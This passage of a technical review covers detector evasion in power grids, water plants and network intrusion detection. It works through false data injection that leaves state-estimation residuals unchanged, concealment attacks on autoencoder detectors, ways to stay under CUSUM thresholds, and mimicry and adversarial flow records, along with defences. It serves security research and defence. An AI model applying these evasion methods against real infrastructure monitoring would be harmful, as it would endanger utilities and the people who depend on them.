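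In an extended version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an attacker who can write to more than *m* − *n* meters always has a hidden attack, whichever meters they are. In the example, *m* − *n* is 1, so any two meters are enough. Operators therefore have to protect at least *n* meters. If they protect fewer, more than *m* − *n* are left to the attacker and a hidden attack exists. If they protect *n* well-chosen meters, those readings alone determine the whole state, and every hidden change has *c* = 0.

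In large grids, the attacker usually needs far fewer meters than the theorem's guarantee requires, because each reading depends on only a few state variables. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on the IEEE test systems, a set of standard model grids. The largest has 300 buses, 1,122 meters and 299 state variables, so the theorem guarantees a hidden attack only to someone who controls more than 823 meters. But a simple search program took about a tenth of a second to find one that needed at most four. Giving one state variable a specific false value took ten meters in most cases.

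These figures apply to an attacker who can choose his meters. An attacker with a random set needs many more. With 30% of the meters, he could mount a hidden attack in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and about 10% on the 118-bus grid. Success became almost certain at 40% of the meters on the 300-bus grid and 60% on the 118-bus grid.

The threshold has to tolerate meter noise, which gives the attacker some additional room. Suppose τ is 0.5 in the three-meter example and the attacker controls only the first meter. Adding δ to its reading leaves a residual of length δ/√3, so if there is no genuine noise, he can add up to 0.87 without being detected. That moves the estimate by 0.58 in *x*₁ and 0.29 in *x*₂. Liu and colleagues proved that, in general, the attacker can cause unlimited error if his meters allow an exact hidden change, and otherwise the error has a maximum proportional to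 the tolerance that the noise leaves him. The same test can therefore be worthless or quite effective, depending on which meters he controls.

Protecting 299 well-chosen meters would rule out exact hidden changes on the 300-bus grid, but that is more than a quarter of the meters, and equipment with encryption is expensive. Attackers face practical difficulties too, because *H* changes whenever a line goes out of service for maintenance or a fault, normally only the control centre has the current version, and many meters are inside guarded substations. In 2009, Liu and colleagues warned that undetected errors could have catastrophic consequences in later stages of grid control. In their more cautious 2011 version, they pointed out that experienced operators may notice something odd. Whether operators would notice depends on what else they can see, because the false estimate describes a physically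 possible grid.

### Non-linear grids and partial knowledge

The AC model replaces *Hx* with a non-linear function *h*(*x*). A hidden attack then has the form

*a* = *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*),

which depends on the current state as well as on the error that the attacker wants. In the DC model he could compute *Hc* once and use it until the grid's configuration changed. In the AC model he has to know roughly what the state is at the time of the attack, and an attack computed from the DC approximation leaves some residual. Liu and colleagues expected such attacks to have limited impact on large grids for this reason.

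The non-linearity makes the attack harder to compute, but it doesn't improve the test. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the test geometrically. The sets of readings that the AC equations permit form a curved surface in the space of possible readings, and the squared residual is the squared distance from the actual readings to that surface. If an attacker moves the readings along the surface, that distance stays the same, so the test can't distinguish the altered readings from genuine ones, however the attacker found them. The same limit applies to learned detectors that compress and reconstruct the readings and check the reconstruction error, since that error is a distance to a learned version of the surface.

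An attacker who doesn't know *h* can try to learn the surface from past readings. In the DC model the surface is flat, and principal component analysis can recover it. For the AC model, an obvious tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and reconstructs the input from the code. The attacker would encode the current readings, change the code slightly and decode the result. Xiao and Weng show with a small example that this can fail even if the autoencoder reconstructs genuine data perfectly. Suppose the only valid readings are squares, so they are never negative. The encoder takes the cube root, and the decoder cubes the code. Every valid reading comes back unchanged. But if the reading is 1 and the attacker shifts its code from 1 to −1, the decoder returns −1, which isn't a square.

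They solve this by building the general form of the power-flow equations, which is the same for every AC grid, into the decoder, so that it has to learn only the coefficients of a particular grid. The attacker therefore needs historical data instead of a plan of the network. However, the formal limit concerns changes to the whole set of readings. An attacker who can write to only some of the meters may be unable to move along the surface at all, as in the example with two protected meters.

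*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees only the present and past readings of the sensors he has compromised, without access to the network plan or the control centre's software. From these readings he estimates how active power responds to voltage angles and how reactive power, the part that flows back and forth between source and load, responds to voltage magnitudes. He then trains a generator network to produce changes that fit these relations, while a second network learns to distinguish the generator's output from genuine readings. The uncompromised sensors still give true readings, which may expose the attack.

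In simulations of the 300-bus grid, with between 10% and 100% of the sensors compromised, the attack evaded the chi-squared test 83.45% of the time and ten learned detectors 84.28% of the time on average. It also substantially misled the control centre about how demand was distributed across the grid. This is weaker than leaving the residual unchanged, and Islam and colleagues do not claim that evasion is guaranteed. An attacker usually has to remain hidden for some time. If the chi-squared test's results on successive hourly readings were independent, only about 11% of attacks would last twelve hours without an alarm. The results are probably not independent, because an attack that passes in one hour may well pass in the next, and operators also get false alarms. But partial knowledge and partial access clearly make evasion less reliable.

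Attackers can also exploit changes in the state that barely affect the readings. If two state variables enter every reading almost entirely as a sum, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 barely changes any reading. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, describe attacks that use past data to find such changes, so that small alterations to the readings cause large errors in the estimated state. The alterations can be about as small as ordinary meter noise. Their proposed detector checks for these attacks in combinations of readings that normally vary very little. In simulations it found attacks that several standard learned detectors missed, but those attacks were designed to evade existing tests and were not adapted to the new detector.

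### Learned detectors and attacks on them

An attack of the form *Hc* may leave the residual unchanged and still produce an unusual state, such as a pattern of demand the grid has never had. A neural network trained on genuine and attacked readings can learn to recognise such states. It works well on attacks like those in its training data but often fails on others. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, trained three types of classifier on attacks of the form *Hc*. On new attacks of the same kind, all three had F1 scores of at least 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). On readings produced by generator neural networks, the neural classifier scored 0.00 in all six tests, and the best of the three types scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

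An attacker who knows the neural detector can also add a second change δ to his false readings *z*ₐ, using the method that Carlini and Wagner developed for images. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, set out the calculation. The attacker minimises

‖δ_c‖ + λ · *g*(*z*ₐ + *H*δ_c),

where *g* and λ have the same roles as the loss term and its constant in the image attack, and "normal" is the attacker's chosen class. What is new is the form of the change, δ = *H*δ_c. The attacker searches over errors in the state instead of over the readings, so every candidate obeys the circuit laws and the residual test has nothing to find. In the AC model the same trick works approximately for small changes. The constraint even reduces the number of variables in the search, since a grid has fewer state variables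 than meters.

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, measured how well several defences withstand attacks of this kind. They simulated four DC grids, trained a detector on 40,000 sets of readings, half of them false, and tested it on 1,000 adversarial sets. Their own defence pads each set, before the detector processes it, with extra values drawn at random from the distributions of readings that matter little to the detector's decision. The table gives the share of adversarial sets that each version detected.

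| Detector | 14 buses | 30 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 35.1% | 30.4% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Network trained on another network's outputs | 45.7% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 48.3% |
| Network trained on adversarial readings | 62.0% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| Network with zeros appended | 93.5% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| Network with random values appended | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

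The attacker in these tests knew the model and its training data, but not the random values or that the detector appended them. This probably explains most of the gap between the upper and the lower rows. Riya and colleagues criticise fixed zeros because an attacker with full knowledge could allow for them, but the zeros did as well as the random values, and slightly better on two of the four grids, apparently because the attacker did not allow for them. Random values would be harder for an informed attacker to handle, but he could average over many draws, as Carlini and Wagner did to defeat the detector that switches off random parts of a network. Riya and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Until those are done, the figures around 60% for the network trained on adversarial readings are a better guide to what a learned detector can do against an attacker who knows it.

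### Changing the grid and the detector

A *moving target defence* changes the system regularly so that the attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. Some transmission lines in a power grid have devices that adjust their reactance, and operators can use these to change *H*, which depends on the reactance. An attack computed from the old matrix then no longer fits the new one exactly.

Suppose the third meter in the earlier example measures the flow on a line with reactance 1. The operators raise the reactance to 1.25, so the meter now measures 0.8(*x*₁ − *x*₂). An attacker who doesn't know this still adds (3, 0, 3) to the readings, but hiding the attack now requires (3, 0, 2.4). The residual has a length of about 0.40, which may or may not exceed the threshold. A larger change in reactance would make the attack easier to detect. But adding (3, 3, 0) remains hidden at any reactance, because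 it doesn't affect the difference between *x*₁ and *x*₂. The operators therefore have to consider which lines to adjust as well as by how much.

Adjusting the lines also costs money, because operators normally set the reactances to minimize generation costs or losses. Chen and colleagues found that changing the reactances alone can expose attacks that evade both the residual test and a neural detector, but only if the changes are large. They therefore combined smaller changes with a second moving target, a detector made of a pool of neural networks that classify each set of readings by majority vote. They built the pool by copying one trained network, adding random noise to each copy's parameters, and retraining each copy on different attacks. They also trained some of the copies on adversarial readings and replaced the whole pool at intervals. A change to the readings that evades one network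 is less likely to evade the majority.

On simulated grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses, the pool detected attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy. When combined with moderate changes to the reactances, it exceeded 99% accuracy and needed fewer networks. The attacker in the combined test knew the old *H* and the original network, but not the new reactances or the networks trained after the change. The test therefore covers an adaptive attack only on the old system.

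That is a reasonable test of a defence meant to make an attacker's knowledge out of date, provided it does so fast enough. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that concluded that changing the reactances every few hours is enough, because an attacker needs longer than that to learn the new settings from the readings. But an intruder in the control centre could compute *Hc* with the new matrix without learning the settings from the readings, and the residual test would again fail to detect the attack. The pool of networks would be the only obstacle left, and the experiment does not show how well it would work against someone who had copied it.

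### Readings with too little noise

The residual test raises an alarm when readings fit the circuit laws too badly. Liu, Wu and Liu propose raising one when readings fit too well, to detect attacks that replace all the genuine readings with the output of a generator network trained on past readings. Such a network usually learns by minimising the squared difference between its output and real data, and the output that does this best is the average of all the readings compatible with the network's input. Averaging preserves whatever the input can predict, such as the relations between flows, but removes the random errors of individual meters. The generated readings therefore lie closer to the surface of valid readings than genuine ones do.

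Generated attacks had much smaller median residuals than genuine readings. On a simulated 14-bus AC grid, the median squared and weighted residual was 40.2 for genuine readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for three kinds of generated attack. The usual test raised an alarm above 56.9. On the 118-bus grid, the median was 354.7 for genuine readings and at most 16.0 for the attacks.

The proposed test keeps an upper threshold and adds a lower one. The defender sets both from genuine readings, so that about 2.5% of them fall below the lower threshold and 2.5% above the upper one. This test detected 89% to 93% of the attacks on the smaller grid and 99% on the larger, while the usual test detected at most 5%. Both tests had a false alarm rate of about 4%, or about four false alarms a day with a set of readings every 15 minutes, as in the simulation's demand data. When the meter errors were correlated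 or not normally distributed, the proposed test's detection rate on the 14-bus grid fell to between 70% and 88%.

Three standard anomaly detectors, applied to the same residuals, each detected at most 6% of the attacks, hardly more than the 5% of genuine readings they wrongly flagged. These detectors are designed to find points far from the normal data, but the attacks are unusual because they are too close to its centre.

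Liu, Wu and Liu tried to evade their own test by stopping the generator's training early, while its mistakes still make up for the missing noise. The test still always detected at least 61% of the attacks, because the residuals of a half-trained generator vary so much that many fall outside the normal range on one side or the other. They explicitly excluded attackers who adapt to the new test, leaving them for future work. One obvious adaptation is to add random noise to the generated readings. The attacker could estimate how much to add from his past data, by measuring how widely real readings scatter around the network's reconstructions of them. If the generator is otherwise accurate, the residuals should return to their normal size. Nobody has yet reported how well this works against the two-sided test.

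The original 2009 attack needs no such adaptation because it adds *Hc* to the genuine readings instead of replacing them. The genuine noise remains, so the residual is neither too large nor too small. But the attacker must know *H*, a requirement that generator networks were meant to remove.

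## Water systems and detectors that learn how a plant behaves

The residual test in a power grid uses equations that engineers wrote in advance. Water plants also obey physical laws. For example, the level of a tank rises by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the base. But modeling a whole plant, including its pumps, valves, pipes and chemical dosing, takes a lot of engineering work, so many detectors instead learn the constraints from recordings of normal operation. These detectors may reject genuine readings that were missing from the recordings and accept readings that no real plant could produce.

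### Reconstruction error

A common choice is the autoencoder. The defender trains it on normal readings only, minimising the squared difference between its input and its output. If the code in between is short, the network can't simply copy its input, and it can succeed only by using relations that hold in normal data. It then tends to rebuild normal readings well and other readings badly. With *n* sensors, the *reconstruction error* at a given moment is

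ε = (1/*n*) · Σ (*r*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²,

where *r*ᵢ is the reading of sensor *i* and *v*ᵢ its reconstruction. The detector raises an alarm when ε exceeds a threshold θ.

Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe always agree, and a very simple autoencoder has to compress their readings to one number. It will learn to store their average and return it for both. Readings of (5, 5) come back as (5, 5), with an error of 0. If an attacker changes the second reading to 1, the reconstruction is (3, 3) and the error is 4. But readings of (9, 9) also come back unchanged, even if the flow never exceeded 6 in the training data. The autoencoder has learned only that the meters agree, so an attacker who controls both can report any flow on both meters without raising the error.

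### Concealing an attack

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) attacked a published detector of this kind in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. In the plants they consider, small industrial computers called PLCs read the sensors, control the pumps and valves, and report to a central monitoring system, where the detector runs. The attacker interferes with the physical process, which makes the readings abnormal, and then alters the readings on their way to the central system so that the detector accepts them. In this *concealment attack*, the false readings only hide the harm done by the interference.

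The experiments used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water distribution network with 43 sensors. It has readings every 15 minutes, covering a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a physical testbed in Singapore. It has readings from 82 sensors every second, covering 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks over two more days.

The detector's designers set θ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. At one reading per second, flagging 0.5% of normal readings would cause 432 false alarms a day, so the detector averages the error over a window of recent readings before comparing it with θ. Without concealment, its recall (the share of time steps during attacks that it flags) was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, with a false alarm rate of about 1% on both.

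Erba and colleagues compared three ways of hiding an attack:

- In a *replay attack*, the attacker records normal readings and sends them again at the same time of day on a later date. He needs no knowledge of the detector.
- The white-box attacker knows the network and the threshold. He finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from its normal range, and keeps the one that lowers the total error most. He repeats this until the error is below θ or he runs out of attempts.
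- The black-box attacker knows only that the defender uses some reconstruction network. He trains his own autoencoder on normal readings that he has intercepted, passes the abnormal readings through it, and sends the output. He also rounds the status of each pump to on or off, and sets the speed of a stopped pump to zero.

The table gives the detector's recall after concealment. When the attacker could alter only some of the sensors, Erba and colleagues chose the ones that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often, as a measure of which were most useful to him. The rows for a single PLC are more realistic because the attacker gets only the sensors connected to that PLC.

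| Sensors the attacker can alter | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL, 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BATADAL, 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| BATADAL, one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
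| WADI, 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| WADI, 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| WADI, one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying old readings on every sensor hides an attack very well because the readings are genuine and consistent with one another. Replaying them on only some sensors can make the attack easier to detect than leaving the readings alone. In the example with two meters, suppose the flow today is 2 and the attacker replays yesterday's 5 on one of them. The readings (5, 2) have an error of 2.25, whereas the true readings (2, 2) have none. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 sensors raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94.

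Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. That fits the BATADAL results quite well but not the WADI results, where replaying 70 of 82 sensors still reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.55, and replaying four well-chosen sensors reduced it to 0.44. On WADI, replay increased recall only when it covered roughly 15 to 60 sensors.

The other two attacks cope much better with limited access, since they adjust the readings to fit those the attacker can't change. On WADI, the white-box attacker needed only four sensors to reduce recall to 0.12. On BATADAL he needed more, and with only two he achieved little. The black-box attacker sometimes did worse with more sensors, probably because his autoencoder doesn't account for which of its outputs will replace real readings. He also had to read all the sensors, even those he couldn't alter. When he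 could read only the sensors of a single PLC, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

The attacker did not need to know which type of network the defender used. On BATADAL, when he controlled every sensor, the same altered readings reduced the recall of two other reconstruction detectors from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18. His attack on the original detector worked about as well on that dataset with a quarter of the normal recordings as with all of them.

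Recall here is the share of attack time steps that the detector flags, so a detector with a recall of 0.12 may still raise several alarms during an attack that lasts hours. The live trial on the WADI testbed gives better evidence of whether whole attacks go unnoticed, although it was small and the attacker controlled all the sensors. Erba and colleagues carried out five physical manipulations lasting between one and 22 minutes. The detector detected four of them without concealment and none with it, whether the attacker used the white-box or the black-box method. The black-box attacker needed about 5 milliseconds to compute each set of false readings, well within the ten seconds between the plant's transmissions.

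### Detectors that accept impossible readings

Concealment attacks imitate the plant's normal behaviour, but some detectors can be evaded without doing so. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four published detectors that learn from data without deep learning. They distinguish three properties of genuine readings. Different sensors agree (*spatial consistency*), each reading follows plausibly from the previous ones (*temporal consistency*), and statistical properties, such as a sensor's average and noise, are typical.

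Three of the four detectors did not flag false signals that violated the physics of the plant. In some cases the attacker only had to report a constant value to reduce recall to 0. The attacks were crude, and Erba and Tippenhauer point out that a person could detect the signals. The detectors had performed well on the recorded attacks in the standard datasets, so they had evidently learned to recognise those attacks without learning the physical constraints. The fourth detector withstood the false signals, which Erba and Tippenhauer attribute to the properties it checks.

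Later work has mostly confirmed that good results on recorded attacks are a poor guide to robustness. Much of it uses data from SWaT, the treatment plant where Urbina and colleagues ran their experiments. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on SWaT from a detector that predicts the next readings, and needed to alter only 2.87 of 12 sensors on average. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven detectors on SWaT data after contaminating their training recordings, and found that detectors that performed well with clean recordings were not necessarily robust. Contaminating training data is a different kind of attack from evasion, but it matters here because the detectors learn their constraints only from those recordings.

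Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tried to improve detection by training on adversarial readings. They altered recorded SWaT attacks to produce 112,480 adversarial samples, added these to the normal recordings, and trained three tree-based classifiers. They report 95% accuracy on the original attack recordings, but they had made the adversarial samples from those same recordings, so the test covers little that is new. Also, 88% of the test records are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 88% accurate.

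### Adding up small deviations

All these tests measure how often a detector notices an attack. Urbina and colleagues measure instead how much damage an undetected attacker can do, and their detector with memory shows what that depends on. At each step *k* it uses the residual *r*(*k*) to update a running total,

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k*−1) + |*r*(*k*)| − δ),

starting from *S*(0) = 0. It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds τ and then resets the total to zero. Engineers call this a *cumulative-sum detector*, or CUSUM.

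If δ = 0.5 and τ = 5, a residual of 3 at every step raises the total from 0 to 2.5, then 5, then 7.5, and the alarm sounds at the third step. A memoryless detector with a threshold of 5 would never sound an alarm for these residuals. But if the residual is 0.5 at every step, the total stays at 0.

An attacker who knows the detector can do slightly better than 0.5 per step. He can start with a residual of 5.5, which brings the total to exactly 5, and then hold it there with residuals of 0.5. After 100 steps, his residuals add up to 5.5 + 99 × 0.5 = 55, compared with 300 under a memoryless detector with a threshold of 3. Over long periods, the attacker's progress depends almost entirely on δ and hardly at all on τ.

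The defender therefore wants δ to be as small as possible, but it has to be larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation. Otherwise the total drifts upwards even without an attack and keeps causing false alarms. So how much an undetected attacker can do depends on how well the model predicts the plant. This is also why the acidity detector did better with the non-linear models than with the linear one.

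Measuring damage per unit of time at a given false alarm rate allows a comparison of detectors whose thresholds can't be compared directly. It also avoids crediting a detector for catching attacks that nobody who knew about it would attempt, which can make conventional tests misleading. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated the fluoridation of drinking water and found that the cumulative sum detector was sensitive to tuning and relatively weak against gradual attacks. PASAD, a detector that learns the typical course of a signal, was more robust. But the study compared how well each detector caught the attacks, so it doesn't show which would allow less damage by an attacker who had studied it.

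### Where errors accumulate and where they fade

The value of limiting δ depends on what the plant does with a small error. In a simple model, the deviation *D* caused by the attacker follows

*D*(*k*+1) = *a* · *D*(*k*) + *e*(*k*),

where *e*(*k*) is the error he adds at each step and *a* is the share of the old deviation that remains. If he may add 0.5 per step and *a* = 1, nothing ever fades and the deviation is 50 after 100 steps. If *a* = 0.9, a tenth of the deviation disappears at each step, and the total can never exceed 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, however long he continues.

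Water tanks are of the first kind, since surplus water stays in the tank until something removes it. In the tank that Urbina and colleagues attacked, the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The attack starts at 0.5 metres and makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. If the reported level rises half as fast, the real level is 1.1 metres when the inlet closes. If the attacker can hide only a tenth of the rise without being detected, the real level is about 0.83 metres when the inlet closes, and the tank does not overflow.

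The detector with memory could prevent an overflow in their experiments, but the attacks lasted only one filling. An attacker could also exaggerate the fall in the level while the tank empties, which would widen the gap between the reported and true levels, and continue through the next cycle. Nothing in the tank corrects the error, so limiting the damage per unit of time only delays an overflow. The delay is still useful if someone checks the level with an independent gauge before the tank overflows.

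Damage per unit of time can be a misleading measure for processes in which errors fade. With *a* = 0.9, the deviation levels off at 5, so the average damage per step approaches zero as the attack goes on. But the attacker can wait until the deviation is close to 5 and then use the one large residual that the cumulative sum allows. The deviation then jumps to about 0.9 × 5 + 5.5 = 10 before it subsides, which is enough to break equipment that fails at 8.

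Urbina and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of a power grid that should run at 60 hertz. The attacker controlled an actuator, the device that carries out the controller's commands, while the detector received the true commands and the true frequency. With a controller that reacts only to the present error, the attacker could keep the frequency far from 60 hertz. A controller with an *integral* term also reacts to the sum of past errors, so its correction grows as long as the error persists. The detector's model predicts that the frequency will respond to that growing correction, so the attacker had to gradually reduce the interference to zero to stay hidden, and the frequency returned to 60 hertz.

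The lasting damage was therefore zero, but the temporary deviation could be large. Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can irreparably damage generators. They allow for this by letting the designer choose the measure of harm, such as the largest deviation or the deviation at the end of the attack. Their basic argument still holds if the defender chooses a measure suited to the process.

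The integral term gave no such protection against attacks on sensors. A controller can correct only errors that appear in its sensor readings, so a false reading makes it steer the plant towards the wrong value. Sensor attacks are also easier to hide, because the attacker chooses the exact reading the detector receives. An attacker who targets an actuator has to predict how the plant will respond, and random disturbances may set off the alarm. An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can leave the residual unchanged, as in the grid, so no choice of δ limits the attack.

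### How much the other sensors help

When an attacker controls some of the sensors but not all, the damage they can do depends on how closely the readings constrain one another. Urbina and colleagues also analysed traffic from a large working water facility in the United States, with more than 100 PLCs, and found 4,310 pairs of significantly correlated signals. When the detector predicted a signal from its own past and from a closely correlated signal, an attacker who controlled only one of the two could do less damage than when the detector treated each signal separately.

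The benefit of a conservation rule shrinks, in relative terms, as the attacker gains access to more sensors. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) measured this for devices that count pedestrians, using a rule much like the one for water in pipes. An attacker with one device could make the system misattribute 9.4% of the city's pedestrian-hours without the rule and 4.3% with it. An attacker with a third of the devices could make it misattribute 62.8% without the rule and about 51% with it.

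A defender would like to know which groups of sensors are dangerous before anyone attacks them. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, propose a score for this, which comes close to turning the measure of Urbina and colleagues upside down. It gives the least evidence that an attack must leave in the detector for each unit of harm,

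Γ = min ‖*Jb*‖ over all changes *b* with *u* · *b* = 1,

where *J* describes how the residual responds to small changes in the readings and *u* how the harm responds. Suppose the residual responds fully to one sensor and only a hundredth as much to another. If the harm depends on the first, Γ is 1. If it depends on the second, Γ is 0.01, and the same detector leaves the attacker a hundred times as much room.

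Chebolu and colleagues tried the score on 17 sensors of a hydraulic test rig, where a model estimates the condition of the cooler, a valve, the pump and the accumulator from the readings. One detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single sensor, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. But when they paired groups of one to four sensors with each of the four components, Γ was zero for 64.7% of the pairs. In those cases, a small change to the readings could shift the model's estimate with almost no effect on the residual. This detector checked only eight combinations of the readings' features, and a version that checked all 85 had no such blind spots.

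A low score does not guarantee a successful attack, because the changes needed may be large and the approximation behind Γ holds only for small ones. Attacks that took the score into account still raised an alarm about half the time, but they made the model overestimate a faulty component's health more than twice as often as attacks designed only to be inconspicuous. Two neural detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no exact blind spots in 128 combinations of sensors and components, but tailored attacks still defeated each in at least 24 combinations.

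## Network traffic and the rules that a valid connection must satisfy

Since the 1990s, computer security has used detectors that learn normal behaviour from recordings. One early type monitors *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. The detector stores short sequences of calls that occur in normal operation and raises an alarm when an unfamiliar sequence appears. An intruder who takes over the program and makes it do something new will probably change the order of its calls.

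*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) describes how an intruder can evade a detector with a *mimicry attack*, which disguises the intrusion as a program's usual behaviour. Wagner and Soto developed a framework for assessing how well a detector withstands such attacks, used it to break a published detector, and worked through an attack on a real implementation. David Wagner later co-wrote the 2017 study of ten image detectors.

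Suppose a program normally runs *open, read, write, close*, and a detector flags any pair of consecutive calls that is not in this sequence. An intruder who opens a file and immediately writes to it triggers the alarm, because the pair *open, write* is new. If he inserts a *read* and ignores the result, the pairs become *open, read* and *read, write*, which are both familiar, and he can change the file without triggering the alarm. The detector checks only the order of the calls, but the harm depends on which file he opens. Later detectors also checked the calls' arguments, such as file names, which limits what he can do undetected.

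### From packets to flow records

Many network detectors work on summaries of traffic. Software groups packets into *flows*, roughly one per connection, and computes a record for each. NSL-KDD, a standard dataset based on data from a 1999 competition, has 41 features per record. They include the protocol, the service (such as web or file transfer), the number of bytes in each direction, a flag for how the connection began or failed, and statistics on other connections in the previous two seconds. A classifier labels each record as benign or as a type of attack, and an attacker wants it to label his malicious connection benign.

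Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues mention three rules for valid flows in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*: UDP flows carry no TCP flags, a flow cannot connect to several services within one packet, and round-trip time cannot be negative. Other rules are exact arithmetic relations between fields.

The attacker sends packets, and the defender's own software computes the record from them. A record that breaks a protocol rule, such as a UDP flow with TCP flags, can therefore arise only if the software is faulty or someone changes the record afterwards, as researchers do in experiments. An attacker outside the monitoring system can't carry out an attack that needs an impossible record, so true protocol rules prevent such attacks and leave a rule check almost nothing to detect. Whether the rules protect the classifier depends on how many harmful records are still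 possible.

### Rules tied to the protocol

Sheatsley and colleagues (2020) derived their rules from the transport protocol, which in NSL-KDD is TCP, UDP or ICMP. They used a program to find which other features occur at least once with each protocol in the training data, counting each service and each flag as a separate feature. TCP occurs with 112 features, UDP with 27 and ICMP with 29.

The attack uses the model's gradients to find the single feature whose change would move the model most towards the label "benign", changes that feature, and repeats. If a change conflicts with the protocol, the attack changes the protocol too. In the paper's example, the attack starts from a UDP flow that uses TFTP, a simple file-transfer service, and the gradients favour switching to FTP, which runs only over TCP. The attack switches the service and the protocol together, sets every feature that doesn't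 occur with TCP to zero, and changes only TCP features from then on.

The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on NSL-KDD and on a newer dataset, UNSW-NB15, about as often as on two image datasets. In one NSL-KDD run, it changed about four features per record on average. Sheatsley and colleagues also counted which features the attack changed most often, and in which direction, then applied the most common changes to every record without further search. Sometimes changing three features was enough to make the model misclassify more than 80% of the test records. These ready-made changes also worked, on average, 97% of the time on models of the same type trained on other parts of the data. An attacker could therefore prepare them on his own model.

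The classifiers were not very accurate even before the attack. In the same NSL-KDD run, the model labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test records (39%) as benign without any alteration, so the attack only had to get the rest misclassified. An overall accuracy of about 77% was normal for this dataset, so the experiment was not unfair, but it provides little evidence of how a strong detector would have performed.

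A more serious doubt is whether the altered connections would still do any harm. The adversarial attack very often set the service to IRC, a chat system, because records with that service were mostly benign in the data. A flood of requests meant to disable a web server would not reach it as chat traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't replay the altered records to find out. Instead, they assumed that keeping the traffic harmful means leaving some features unchanged, and they froze random sets of features. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and it was slightly below 50% with five. They ran this test on the 317 records that best represented their classes according to the model.

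An attacker evidently needs access to only a few features to change the label. But the features that define a flood may well be the ones the classifier relies on most. If so, freezing them could reduce the success rate more than freezing random features did.

### Learning rules from examples

A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) used a program that learns rules of any kind, not only those tied to the protocol. The method comes from Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s. It starts with a list of every rule that could hold and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks.

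The paper illustrates this with two protocols and three services. SSH, for remote login, runs only over TCP. NTP, which synchronises clocks, runs only over UDP. DNS, which looks up internet addresses, can use either. A candidate rule has the form

protocol ∈ *P* or service ∈ *S*,

where *P* and *S* are sets of permitted values. Neither may be empty, and neither may contain every value, since such a rule would never reject anything. That leaves two choices for *P* and six for *S*, or 12 candidate rules. The training data consist of four records:

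1. SSH over TCP deletes the three rules that have *P* = {UDP} and an *S* without SSH.
2. DNS over TCP deletes two more rules with *P* = {UDP}.
3. DNS over UDP deletes the three rules that have *P* = {TCP} and an *S* without DNS.
4. NTP over UDP deletes two more rules with *P* = {TCP}.

Two rules remain. The first requires the protocol to be TCP or the service to be DNS or NTP, which rejects SSH over UDP. The second requires the protocol to be UDP or the service to be SSH or DNS, which rejects NTP over TCP. Together they accept exactly the four valid combinations of protocol and service.

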